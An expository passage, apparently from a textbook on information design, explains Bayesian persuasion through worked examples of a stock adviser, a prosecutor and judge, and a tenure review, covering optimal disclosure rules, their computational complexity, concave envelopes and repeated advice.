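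| Pair of stocks | Probability | Best recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 0.01 | Either |
| Low and moderate | 0.09 | Moderate |
| Low and high | 0.09 | High |
| Moderate and moderate | 0.2025 | Either |
| Moderate and high | 0.405 | Moderate with probability 5/6, high with probability 1/6 |
| High and high | 0.2025 | Either |

Putting these probabilities into the constraint gives 0.045 + 0.09 + 0.2025 × (1/6 − 5/6), which equals zero. A recommended stock is low 1 per cent of the time, moderate 63 per cent and high 36 per cent. The other stock is low 19 per cent of the time, moderate 27 per cent and high 54 per cent. Both have an expected short-term return of 1.35, so the investor is indifferent and follows the advice.

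| Rule | Adviser | Investor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.2925 | 1.6875 | 1.98 |
| No disclosure | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| Best recommendations | 0.63 | 1.35 | 1.98 |
| Always moderate, if he obeyed | 0.6975 | 1.2825 | 1.98 |

Full disclosure is now much worse for the adviser than silence, because a fully informed investor buys a high stock whenever there is one, and there is one about 70 per cent of the time. The best rule gives the adviser 40 per cent more than silence does, and the investor does exactly as well as he would under silence.

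### Obedience as a budget

The last column of the table gives a short proof that she cannot do better. A moderate stock is worth 1 to each of them, and a high stock is worth 0 to her and 2 to him, so the total is 2 in both cases. A low stock is worth nothing to either. Since both stocks are low 1 per cent of the time, the two payoffs cannot add up to more than 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. The investor can get 1.35 by ignoring the advice, which leaves at most 0.63 for her.

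If the adviser says nothing, the total is only 1.80, because 9 per cent of the time the receiver picks a low stock when the other was better. Warning him off these stocks adds 0.18 to the total, and under the best rule the adviser keeps the whole gain.

We can also compare the investor's returns under the rule with those from a coin toss. When one stock is low and the other moderate, the advice gains him half a unit on average. This happens 9 per cent of the time, so it adds 0.045 to his expected return. When one is low and the other high, which also happens 9 per cent of the time, the advice gains him a full unit and adds 0.09. The adviser can therefore lose him up to 0.135 on other pairs before he would do better with a coin. She uses all of this when one stock is moderate and the other high, which happens 40.5 per cent of the time. She recommends the moderate stock in five of six such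 cases, where a coin would pick it in three. Each extra moderate recommendation loses him one unit, so his expected loss is 0.405 × 1/3 = 0.135.

*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that only the budget matters in a symmetric problem, where swapping the options does not change the odds. If the scheme also treats the options alike, the receiver obeys exactly when following the advice gives him at least as high a payoff as choosing one fixed option without it. This is because an option's payoff when the sender recommends it and its payoff when she does not average out to its payoff without advice. If the recommended option is at or above that level, the others are at or below it. One inequality therefore replaces all n(n − 1) obedience constraints.

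They also show that the sender uses the budget best by scoring each option as her own payoff plus a fixed weight times the receiver's, and recommending the option with the highest score. The weight is the same in every state. If it differed, she could gain by favouring herself slightly more where this hurts the receiver least and compensating him elsewhere. In the example the weight is 1. Moderate and high stocks then both score 2 and low stocks score 0, so she never recommends low stocks and splits the ties between the other two in whatever proportion balances the budget. With the equal odds of the earlier example, she didn't need the whole budget, and the weight was 0.

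One of their examples is a retailer who recommends one of three products. One product is worth 1 to her and 0 to the customer, another is worth 0 to her and 1 to him, and the third is worthless to both. The customer cannot tell them apart. Without advice he gets 1/3 on average, so she must recommend his favourite a third of the time, and she can recommend her own the rest. This earns her 2/3, twice what silence would. (The paper's introduction gives 1/3 as the best she can do, but its own budget rule gives 2/3.)

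### How many bad stocks the adviser needs

If there were no low stocks, every purchase would give the adviser and the investor a combined payoff of 2, so the adviser could gain only what the investor lost. The investor can always get at least the payoff he would get if she said nothing, so she could not gain from persuasion. She could recommend a moderate stock over a high one only as often as she recommended a high one over a moderate one.

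The next table keeps moderate and high stocks equally common and varies the share of low ones.

| Share of low stocks | Adviser, no disclosure | Adviser, best rule | Chance that any stock is moderate | How often she recommends moderate over high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.475 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 83% |
| 1 in 7 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
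| 1 in 3 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 100% |

The adviser benefits from a worse market until one stock in seven is low. More low stocks mean fewer moderate ones, but they also make her warnings more valuable, and up to that point the second effect is stronger. From that point on, her warnings are valuable enough that the investor will follow her advice even if she recommends every moderate stock, so further low stocks only reduce the number of moderate ones.

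### When the list of stocks is long

With m types and n stocks, there are mⁿ states. For three types and ten stocks, there are 59,049 states and the program has 590,490 unknowns. With twenty stocks, there are about 3.5 billion states. The adviser only needs a recommendation for the state that occurs, but it has to fit a rule that the investor would obey, so she cannot ignore the other states.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For a long list of stocks, the input is the odds and returns of the types, which fit on one page, so even writing out all the states takes too long to count as efficient.

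Dughmi and Xu found an efficient method for stocks with identical, independent odds. It starts from the earlier symmetry result that at least one best rule treats all the stocks alike. To prove this, they take any best rule and let the adviser shuffle the stocks' names before applying it, then translate the recommendation back to the original names. Because the odds are identical, the shuffled list is as likely as the original, so the rule earns her the same and the investor still obeys. Averaging over every possible shuffle gives a rule that treats all the stocks alike. The investor obeys this rule too because the obedience constraints are linear, as they were when we merged signals.

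A symmetric rule is easy to describe. For each type t, let xₜ be the chance that a given stock is of type t and the adviser recommends it. Let yₜ be the chance that it is of type t and she recommends one particular other stock. Any stock of type t either gets the recommendation or loses it to one of the n − 1 others, so

xₜ + (n − 1) yₜ = qₜ,

where qₜ is the probability of type t. Each stock gets the recommendation equally often, so the xₜ add up to 1/n. If sₜ and rₜ are the adviser's and investor's payoffs from type t, the whole problem becomes: maximise n Σ sₜ xₜ, subject to Σ rₜ xₜ ≥ Σ rₜ yₜ. In place of mⁿ states there are now m unknowns.

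However, not every set of numbers xₜ corresponds to a rule, since the adviser cannot recommend a moderate stock on a day when there is none.

### The link to auctions

Economists had already solved this part of the problem for auctions. Suppose that a seller has one item and n bidders, whose types are random and independent, and wants each type of bidder to win with a certain probability. By Border's theorem, some way of choosing the winner achieves this if and only if, for every set of types, the chance that the winner's type is in the set is no more than the chance that at least one bidder's type is in the set.

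Dughmi and Xu treat the stocks as bidders and the recommendation as the item. A stock of type t wins with probability xₜ/qₜ, and the item must always go to a bidder because the adviser always recommends a stock. In the example with 10 per cent low stocks, the winner is moderate with probability 0.63. At least one stock is moderate with probability 0.6975, so that test is slack. The winner is moderate or high with probability 0.99, which equals the probability that at least one stock is moderate or high. That test is tight because the adviser never recommends a low stock over a better one.

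There are 2ᵐ tests, one for each set of types, but a quick procedure can either confirm that any proposed numbers pass them all or find one that they fail. The ellipsoid method, which solves linear programs, needs only such a procedure, so the best rule can be found in time polynomial in m and n. To use the rule, the adviser enters the stocks' actual types as if they were bids and recommends the winner.

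An auctioneer worries that bidders will misstate their types. Stocks don't report their types, so that problem doesn't arise here, but the investor may decide to buy a stock other than the one recommended.

The method of Gradwohl and colleagues solves a small linear program for each possible weight on the receiver's payoff, without using auctions. Because it relies only on symmetry, it also works when the options are not independent, as with the retailer's three products, where a customer who finds one learns something about the other two. It can also handle an adviser who can name only k of the n stocks. In a symmetric problem, such an adviser keeps at least k/n of her best payoff, and in some cases exactly k/n.

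### Labelling each stock separately

Dughmi and Xu's simpler scheme drops Border's tests and solves the small program that remains. The adviser then labels each stock HIGH or LOW without looking at the others, giving a stock of type t the label HIGH with probability xₜ/qₜ. (The labels say how strongly she favours the stock and have nothing to do with the high type.)

With 10 per cent low stocks, the small program lets the adviser assume that a recommended stock is never low. Its solution labels 13 in 18 moderate stocks HIGH, along with 7 in 18 high stocks and no low ones. A stock labelled HIGH is moderate 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than under the true best rule. But a quarter of the time neither stock gets the label, and the investor has to choose between two LOW stocks, each of which is moderate only 25 per cent of the time. The adviser therefore gets 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25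 × 0.25 = 0.55, compared with 0.63 under the best rule and 0.45 from silence.

The earlier guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, comes from the same calculation. Dropping constraints can only raise a program's value, so its solution is worth at least as much as the best real rule. The adviser receives that full value whenever at least one stock is labelled HIGH. Each stock gets that label independently with probability 1/n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 75 per cent for two stocks and 65 per cent for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e. If no payoff is negative, the cases with no HIGH label cannot reduce the adviser's expected payoff.

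Dughmi and Xu left open whether separate signals would do as well if the options had different odds. *Decentralized Signaling Mechanisms* (Mirzavand Boroujeni, Iyer and Cooper, 2025) gives a partial answer. In one example, a county wants residents to get vaccinated at any of K centres, and each centre publishes information about its own waiting time. If the waiting times are independent, the best separate signals persuade at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴷ of the residents a central office could persuade, and no higher guarantee is possible. Each centre can find its signal by solving one small linear program. The result does not cover an adviser whose payoff depends on a stock's type, because it assumes the sender cares only whether residents get vaccinated.

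For ten centres, the guarantee is about 65 per cent if the waiting times are independent, but it drops to 10 per cent if they can be correlated. Mirzavand Boroujeni and colleagues show that no one could raise the guarantee for correlated waiting times above 26 per cent.

It also matters that the receiver picks one option from a list. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a receiver who cares about a total, such as a board deciding whether to launch a product in several regions. Suppose there are two regions, each equally likely to make 1 or lose 2, and the board approves if the expected total is not negative. A manager who sees both results can give the same report in every case except a double loss and win approval 3/4 of the time. If each branch reports only on its own region, the best she can arrange is 3/5, by having one branch say nothing. A bad forecast for one region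 lowers the total the board cares about, whereas an investor choosing between stocks can ignore one with a bad label.

For totals, separate reports cannot guarantee any fixed fraction, such as 63 per cent, of what joint reports achieve, even with two sources. Jia and colleagues prove that if joint reports win approval with probability p, separate reports can win it with probability at least p²/36. This bound holds for any number of independent sources, but the factor of 1/36 makes it weak in any particular case.

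### Stocks with different odds

The link to auctions requires identical odds, which real stocks do not have. Dughmi and Xu prove that when the stocks are independent but not identical, computing the adviser's best expected payoff is #P-hard. The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions, while NP covers problems of deciding whether a solution exists. No polynomial-time method can solve a #P-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

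The proof starts from an average that is known to be hard to compute. Each of n numbers is given a plus or minus sign by a coin toss, and the Average is the expected size of their total, ignoring its sign. The obvious method adds up 2ⁿ cases. Dughmi and Xu turn this into a persuasion problem with one safe asset, which pays the adviser a tiny amount and the investor nothing, and n risky assets, on which he always loses what she gains. She has no reason to help him tell the risky assets apart, so she needs only two signals, one for the safe asset and one for a risky one. They choose the payoffs so that anyone who could compute her best payoff could also compute the average.

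The result surprised them because Border's theorem does hold for bidders with different odds. It shows that the efficient method depends heavily on symmetry. They also find that, even with identical stocks of only two types, the problem becomes #P-hard again if we replace the adviser's payoff with an arbitrary weighted sum that treats the stocks differently.

The theorem covers only the value of the best rule. The adviser might still be able to produce the right recommendation for each state as it arises without knowing that value. Some auctions work this way, but Dughmi and Xu could not say whether persuasion can.

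Gradwohl and colleagues give an efficient method for independent, non-identical options that earns the sender at least 37.5 per cent of her best possible payoff, and close to 63 per cent when she has many signals. The method requires that, under some optimal scheme, every recommendation gives the receiver an expected payoff at least as high as he would get by choosing without advice. This holds, for example, if he is choosing between stocks and a savings account whose certain return matches the best stock's expected return.

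The problem is harder if the investor buys several stocks at once. Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, let him choose any portfolio of up to k stocks. The number of portfolios grows very quickly, and each needs its own recommendation. They prove that guaranteeing the adviser any fixed fraction of her best payoff is NP-hard, which rules out an efficient method unless P = NP. But if the number of states is small and fixed, they can solve the problem exactly in polynomial time by listing only the portfolios that could be best under some belief.

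The results are similar for Yang and Zhang's receiver, who accepts any nearly best action. Exact solutions can be computed efficiently when there are few states or few actions, but not in general unless P = NP. Their approximation algorithm for the general case runs in slightly more than polynomial time.

In most of these results, the difficulty comes from describing the problem compactly. If the input is a complete table of states and actions, the ordinary linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the table. Similarly, the hardness result in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026), where the receiver gives extra weight to his worst outcomes, applies to compact descriptions of his attitude to risk, not to problems written out in full.

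### Learning the prior from samples

An adviser may not have a compact description either, because stock returns depend on one another in complicated ways. She may have only a simulator that generates realistic scenarios. Dughmi and Xu's last method needs only such a simulator, and it works for any prior, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

1. The adviser observes the actual state.
2. She draws a large number of other states from the simulator and hides the actual one at a random place among them.
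3. She solves the linear program as if the states on this list were the only ones and all equally likely. She relaxes each obedience constraint slightly, so that a recommended action may fall short of another by up to a small amount δ.
4. She gives the recommendation that the solution prescribes for the actual state.

The investor has reason to follow the advice even though he does not see the list. The actual state comes from the same distribution as the others, so the result is the same as if she had drawn the whole list first and then picked one state at random to be the real one. The advice is obedient to within δ for every list she could have drawn, so it is also obedient to within δ on average over all of them.

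The scheme gives the adviser a payoff within δ of the best she can get from fully obedient advice. The proof requires 256 n²/δ⁴ × log(4n/δ) samples, a number that is large but does not depend on the number of states. For ten stocks and δ = 0.1, that is about 1.5 billion samples. If each stock has three types, she would do far better to list all 59,049 states. Sampling becomes worthwhile when there are too many states to list, or infinitely many.

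Dughmi and Xu prove that if she knows the prior only through samples, no fixed number of them, however large, can guarantee fully obedient advice that also comes reasonably close to her best payoff, even with two actions and two states. A fixed number also cannot guarantee the full best payoff while keeping the investor's temptation to disobey below 1/4.

Two priors can be almost impossible to tell apart and still require different advice, and the stock example has a mild form of this problem. The adviser's best rule for a market with 10 per cent low stocks leaves the investor indifferent between the two stocks. If the true share is 9 per cent, with moderate and high stocks still equally common, the recommended stock is worth 0.03 less to the investor than the other. An investor who knows the true odds then buys the other one, and the adviser's payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.28.

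## Choosing how much to disclose by looking at beliefs

The linear program searches over what the sender might say in each state. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the same problem by considering what the receiver might believe afterwards. With only two states, this can be done by drawing a line on a graph.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. She gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full outcome. His investigation is therefore a signalling scheme, and his legal duty commits him to it.

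### Posteriors instead of signals

The judge's verdict depends only on her posterior, so two investigations that produce the same posteriors equally often give the prosecutor the same expected payoff. We can therefore write the sender's expected payoff as a function v(μ) of the receiver's belief μ, assuming the receiver takes the best action at that belief. The belief also gives the right probabilities for calculating this payoff, since among all the cases in which a signal leaves the judge 60 per cent sure of guilt, 60 per cent of the defendants are guilty.

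The sender cannot produce just any posteriors. They must average to the prior, a requirement known as Bayes plausibility. To prove it, let τ(σ) be the overall probability of signal σ. Bayes' rule, multiplied through by τ(σ), is

τ(σ) μ(θ | σ) = μ₀(θ) φ(σ | θ).

Adding this up over all the signals gives

Σ_σ τ(σ) μ(θ | σ) = μ₀(θ) Σ_σ φ(σ | θ) = μ₀(θ),

because in each state the probabilities of the signals add up to 1.

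The converse also holds: a sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. She picks the posteriors μ(θ | σ) and their probabilities τ(σ), and then sets

φ(σ | θ) = τ(σ) μ(θ | σ) ÷ μ₀(θ).

These numbers add up to 1 in each state because the posteriors average to the prior, and applying Bayes' rule to them gives the posteriors the sender picked. So the prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief in guilt from 30 per cent, but he can choose how her beliefs are spread around that average.

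### The best investigation

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor establishes the truth in every case, the judge convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty.

To do better, he needs her to reach a belief of one half as often as possible. Her beliefs must average 0.3, so she can be at 0.5 at most 60 per cent of the time, and then only if she is at 0 for the rest. The formula gives the investigation that produces these two posteriors:

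- Probability of reporting "guilty" when the defendant is guilty: 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1
- Probability of reporting "guilty" when the defendant is innocent: 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7

Of 100 defendants, the investigation produces a "guilty" report for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She still convicts these 60, because each defendant with a "guilty" report is as likely to be guilty as not.

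### Drawing the concave envelope

A graph of this has the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is a step function, equal to 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

A straight line can join the points on the step at any two posteriors, one on each side of the prior. Since the posteriors average to the prior, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height of this line where the belief is 0.3. Full disclosure joins (0, 0) to (1, 1), which gives an expected payoff of 0.3. The best choice joins (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), which gives 0.6.

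The greatest possible heights above all the priors form the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the sender's payoff. (A curve is concave if a straight line joining two of its points never passes above it, and convex if the line never passes below it.) For the prosecutor, the envelope rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then stays flat to (1, 1). Its height at the prior is his best payoff, which he gets by producing the posteriors at the two ends of the straight segment above the prior. The umbrella forecaster has the same graph but a prior of 0.2, where the envelope's height is 0.4, matching her 40 hires in 100 days.

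In the 2009 draft of their paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender never needs more posteriors than there are states. The prosecutor's case has two states, guilty and innocent, so he could not gain by having his investigation return a third result such as "probably guilty".

*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) gives a quick way to check that a scheme is the best one. Here, the rising part of the envelope extends to a line with height 2μ. The step is never above this line, so whatever posteriors the prosecutor produces, his expected payoff is at most twice their average, or 0.6.

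They read the heights of the line at its two ends as prices, here 2 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one. A wholesaler who wants to buy all the prosecutor's cases must offer enough that the prosecutor can never earn more by combining them himself, and the lowest such offer equals what the best scheme earns. A guilty defendant is worth two convictions because the judge convicts him along with an innocent defendant she cannot tell from him.

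### Everything, nothing or something in between

If the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, disclosing nothing is optimal, because the line segment between any two points on the payoff's graph lies on or below the graph. If the payoff is convex, disclosing everything is optimal, because spreading the posteriors as far apart as possible never lowers her expected payoff.

If the receiver shares the sender's interests, her expected payoff is a convex function of his belief. For any fixed action, her expected payoff plotted against his belief is a straight line. At each belief, he picks the action that gives her the highest payoff, so her payoff follows the upper edge of these lines, which is convex. If his interests are exactly opposed to hers, he picks the action that gives her the lowest payoff, so her payoff follows the lower edge, which is concave.

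In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician. She wants the best policy for society, which is a number between 0 and 1, and adopts her average estimate of it. The lobbyist's favourite policy is α times the best one plus 1 − α times a fixed target above 1, so α measures how closely his favourite follows the best policy. His loss is the square of the distance between his favourite and the policy she adopts. The study can change his average payoff only through one term, 2α − 1 times the square of her estimate. A square is convex, so he should commission a fully revealing study if α is above one half and no study if it is below.

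A biased study is never uniquely best for the lobbyist, yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest three possible reasons: the intended audience is not fully rational, lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or the real payoffs differ from those in the example.

Full disclosure can be best even when the sender's payoff is not convex in the receiver's belief. Dworczak and Kolotilin derive the exact condition: full disclosure is best if and only if, at every belief, the sender's payoff is no greater than what she would get on average if the receiver, starting from that belief, learned the state. With two states, the payoff curve must never rise above the straight line joining its two ends. The prosecutor's payoff curve violates this condition at a belief of 0.5, where his payoff is 1 and the line's height is 0.5.

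This test does not involve the prior, so a sender who should disclose everything at one prior should do so at any other. She should disclose nothing only at priors where the payoff curve touches its envelope. The prosecutor should therefore disclose nothing if the judge initially thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence, but should disclose something if the judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3.

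Partial disclosure is best where neither test holds. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2009 draft, a university reviews a young professor halfway to her tenure decision. She does not know whether her talent is ordinary or high. With effort a, between 0 and 1, she produces research of quality a if her talent is ordinary and 2a if it is high. She gets tenure if the quality reaches 1.5. Effort lowers her payoff by a², and the quality of her research counts toward her payoff only if she gets tenure. The university wants the highest expected quality.

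An ordinary professor cannot reach 1.5, and a highly talented one needs an effort of at least 3/4. The professor therefore gives up if she puts the probability of high talent below 3/8. Between 3/8 and 3/4 she makes an effort of exactly 3/4, and above that her effort equals her belief. The university's payoff is 0 until her belief reaches 3/8, where it jumps to 1.03. It then rises to 2 when she is certain of high talent, staying below the straight line between those two points. The envelope has two straight segments, from (0, 0) to (3/8, 1.03) and from there to (1, 2).

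| Prior probability of high talent | No disclosure | Full disclosure | Best review | Posteriors it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0 and 3/8 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 3/8 and 1 |

With a prior of 0.3, the review should tell some ordinary professors that they are ordinary, so that the rest have enough hope to keep working. With a prior of 0.5, it should instead tell 40 per cent of the highly talented professors that they are highly talented and give everyone else the same lukewarm report. It should no longer tell any ordinary professor the truth, because she would stop working, while the lukewarm report would keep her effort at 3/4.

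### When persuasion helps at all

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give conditions that we can check without a graph. They compare the receiver's default, the action he would take without any advice, with what he would do if the sender privately came to hold some other belief and shared it with him. If there is no belief she would rather share than let him take the default, she cannot gain from persuasion. If there is at least one, and the receiver's expected payoff from his default exceeds that from every other action by at least some fixed margin, she can always gain.

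The proof uses just two posteriors. One is a belief that the sender would share. The other is on the opposite side of the prior, close enough to it that the receiver still takes the default. For the prosecutor, these could be 1 and 0.29. The judge would then be certain of guilt in 1.4 per cent of cases. In the rest, she would be slightly less suspicious than before and would acquit, as she would have done anyway, so the prosecutor gains a few convictions and loses none.

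When the receiver has finitely many actions, his default has such a margin at almost every prior. The stock investor with two identical stocks is an exception, since he is indifferent before he gets any advice. His adviser still gains from persuasion, so the margin is not necessary for the sender to benefit.

The politician in the lobbying example never has such a margin. She likes one policy best, but policies very close to it are almost as good for her, so every small piece of news can change her choice. A lobbyist with α below one half would like to show her evidence that the best policy is 1, but to do so he must sometimes give her bad news, which lowers the policy she chooses. With α this low, he loses more from the bad news than he gains from the good. The prosecutor loses nothing from bad news because the judge was going to acquit anyway.

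### What the receiver believes at the optimum

When the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If the prosecutor's investigation sometimes cleared a guilty defendant, he could report that defendant as guilty instead, which would add a conviction and make his "guilty" reports more credible.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if a receiver takes an action that the sender likes least in every state, then under the sender's best scheme he gives no probability to any state in which another action would be at least as good for him. With more than two states, he may still be unsure which state he is in. For example, a car salesman can arrange a test drive that puts off only buyers for whom the car is certainly wrong, and those buyers need not learn how wrong it is.

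The remaining buyers are barely keen enough to buy, just as the judge is barely suspicious enough to convict. On the graph, the judge's belief is exactly at the edge of the step.

The general result about indifference, mentioned earlier with the stock adviser, requires finitely many actions and a sender who gains from persuasion. It covers beliefs that give every state some probability, as well as beliefs that lead to an action the sender could not improve on. It leaves out knife-edge cases in which a single action is at least as good for the sender as the receiver's choice at every belief, but only equally good at some belief where the receiver chooses a different action.

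### More information and closer interests

Suppose the prosecutor always reports the guilty as guilty, and we vary the share of innocent defendants that he also reports as guilty. The investigation becomes more informative as this share falls.

| Innocent defendants reported as guilty | Judge's belief after "guilty" | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 1/2 | 46% | 0% | 70% |
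| 3/7 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 1/5 | 68% | 44% | 86% |
| None | 100% | 30% | 100% |

A more informative investigation never makes the judge worse off. It doesn't help the prosecutor until it is just informative enough to convince the judge to convict, and beyond that point he loses convictions of innocent people with every improvement.

This is also why he may disclose less to a judge whose preferences are closer to his. Suppose she regards freeing a guilty defendant as one and a half times as bad as convicting an innocent one, and so convicts at a belief of 0.4. He can now report 45 of the 70 innocent defendants as guilty, instead of 30, and win 75 convictions in 100 cases. If she would convict at 0.3, he discloses nothing and she convicts everyone. His payoff is then the highest possible, but he gains nothing from persuasion.

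Closer interests have the opposite effect on the lobbyist, who switches from no study to a fully revealing one when α rises past one half. His fixed target makes no difference, however far it is from anything the politician would choose. Similarly, a sender who always wants an action higher than the receiver's by some fixed amount should disclose everything, however large that amount is. The 2009 draft contrasts this with cheap talk, where a gap of more than 1/4 prevents all communication in Crawford and Sobel's main example. A committed sender cannot raise the receiver's average estimate, because it must equal the prior average. She can only make his action fit the facts better, which both of them want.

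Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, study which changes in the sender's payoff lead her to disclose more. With two states, their rule concerns every pair of beliefs between which the old payoff curve never rises above the straight line joining its values at those two beliefs. If the new curve also never rises above its own line between each such pair, and is strictly below it wherever the old curve was strictly below its line, the sender will disclose at least as much as before. This condition holds, for instance, when she becomes less averse to risk.

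With three or more states, such a change still cannot make her best scheme strictly less informative, but it can lead her to reveal different facts, so that neither the old scheme nor the new one is more informative than the other. Curello and Sinander show that with this many states, guaranteeing more disclosure at every prior usually requires strong restrictions on the shape of her payoff.

### Few states or many

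We can draw the payoff as a curve above a line when there are two states, or as a surface above a triangle when there are three. Dughmi and Xu's example with two stocks has nine states, so a graph of the adviser's payoff would need eight dimensions for the investor's beliefs alone. The adviser's problem is still easy to solve as a linear program, since it has only 18 unknowns.

The graph works better than a linear program when there are few states and many actions. The professor can choose any effort between 0 and 1, so a linear program would need a separate recommendation for each of infinitely many efforts, while the graph shows immediately that two posteriors are enough. Yang and Zhang combine the two methods when there are few states. They first use the geometry of beliefs to find which groups of actions could be acceptable to the receiver at the same time, then solve a linear program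 that contains only those groups.

When payoffs depend only on the receiver's average estimate of a number, we can graph the sender's payoff against that estimate, however many states there are. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this graph is enough to tell whether the sender can gain, but it gives only an upper limit on her payoff. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1, and the sender's payoff is the square of the receiver's estimate. The envelope equals 1 everywhere. But if the state is 0 in 98 per cent of cases, the best she can do is disclose everything, which gives her an average payoff of only 0.02. To get 1, she would always have to convince the receiver that the state is not 0, even though it usually is.

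Dworczak and Kolotilin say the envelope is "not always a tractable approach", but their prices work with any finite number of states. In the market with 10 per cent low stocks, the adviser's best payoff was 0.63. We can confirm this by pricing each pair of stocks at 2 minus the pair's average short-term return, or at 0 if both are low.

| Pair of stocks | Probability | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 0.01 | 0 |
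| Low and moderate | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Low and high | 0.09 | 1 |
| Moderate and moderate | 0.2025 | 1 |
| Moderate and high | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| High and high | 0.2025 | 0 |

At any belief, the stock the investor buys has an expected return at least as high as the average of the two, and the adviser's and investor's expected payoffs from it add up to at most 2. Her expected payoff therefore cannot exceed 2 minus the average expected return of the two stocks, which gives a limit of 0.63 at the prior. For a pair with one low and one high stock, 2 minus the average return is 1, even though the adviser earns nothing from either stock. Recommending the high stock gives the investor 1 more than he would expect from choosing at random, which lets her recommend a moderate stock over a high one one more time when she sees such a pair.

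## Repeated advice when the market changes by itself

The adviser in the earlier sections gave advice once. Renault and colleagues study an adviser who meets the same investor every round and earns a fixed fee each time the investor chooses to invest rather than stay out. Investing brings the investor a return r(θ), net of the fee, that depends on the market state θ.

The state follows a Markov chain, so the odds for the next round depend only on the current state. Neither the adviser nor the investor can influence the state. The adviser sees each state as it occurs, and the investor always knows which disclosure rule she is using. He is myopic, so he invests whenever his expected return for that round is at least zero. He learns about the current state only from her and does not observe the returns on his earlier investments.

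A market that is bad today will probably be bad tomorrow. To make her recommendations credible, the adviser has to admit in some rounds that the market is bad, and each admission leaves the investor more pessimistic in the next round. Disclosure can therefore win her a fee today, but it uses up an informational advantage she could have used in later rounds.

### The problem as an equation

Let p be the investor's belief at the start of a round and q his belief after hearing the advice. Before the next round the market may change, so his belief drifts from q to a new starting point, φ(q). The adviser's best payoff from belief p, written V(p), satisfies the dynamic programming equation

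V(p) = max { (1 − δ) Pr(he invests at q) + δ E[V(φ(q))] },

where the maximum is over all the ways of spreading q that average to p. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures her patience. The factor 1 − δ scales the payoff so that she gets 1 if he invests in every round.

V is concave. At a belief halfway between two others, the adviser could send a message that moves the investor to one or the other with equal probability, and then follow her best strategy from there. V at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of V at the two ends. Since φ is linear, spreading the investor's beliefs can never raise the second term of the equation.

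She should therefore stay silent while he is already willing to invest. Silence guarantees her this round's fee, and disclosure could only lower her later payoff. She can still tell him anything useful tomorrow. When he is unwilling, she must trade off this round's fee against her later payoff, because she can earn a fee now only by spreading his beliefs.

Under the greedy policy, the adviser resolves this conflict by maximising the chance that the investor invests in the current round. If he is already willing to invest, she says nothing. Otherwise she discloses only as much as she must to maximise that chance. Given his belief, her choice does not depend on δ or on how the market moves, but she needs to know how it moves to track his belief.

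With several bad states, she recommends investing in every good state, then adds the bad states in order of increasing loss until the investor's expected return falls to zero. Suppose the returns are 2, −1 and −4, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The good state adds 0.6 to the expected return and the mild bad state subtracts 0.3. The remaining 0.3 offsets the loss from including 0.075 of the worst state's 0.4 probability, so he invests 67.5 per cent of the time.

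### A market that is good 30 per cent of the time

The following case is a new calculation using the model. The market is good or bad, and the investor invests if he thinks the probability of a good market is at least one half. In each round there is an 80 per cent chance that the state simply carries over. Otherwise chance draws a new state, which is good with probability 0.3. In the long run the market is therefore good 30 per cent of the time, and the investor's belief drifts by the rule

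φ(q) = 0.3 + 0.8 (q − 0.3).

The investor initially believes the state is good with probability 0.3. If the adviser says nothing, his belief stays at 0.3 and he never invests. If she always tells him the state, he invests in the 30 per cent of rounds when it is good.

Under the greedy policy, her advice moves his belief that the market is good to either 0.5 or 0. At 0.5 he invests and starts the next round at 0.46, while at 0 he knows the market is bad and starts the next round at 0.06. She always says "invest" in a good market, and the table shows how often she also says it in a bad one.

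| Previous round | Belief before advice | "Invest" in a bad market | He invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 0.30 | 43% | 60% |
| He invested | 0.46 | 85% | 92% |
| He stayed out | 0.06 | 6% | 12% |

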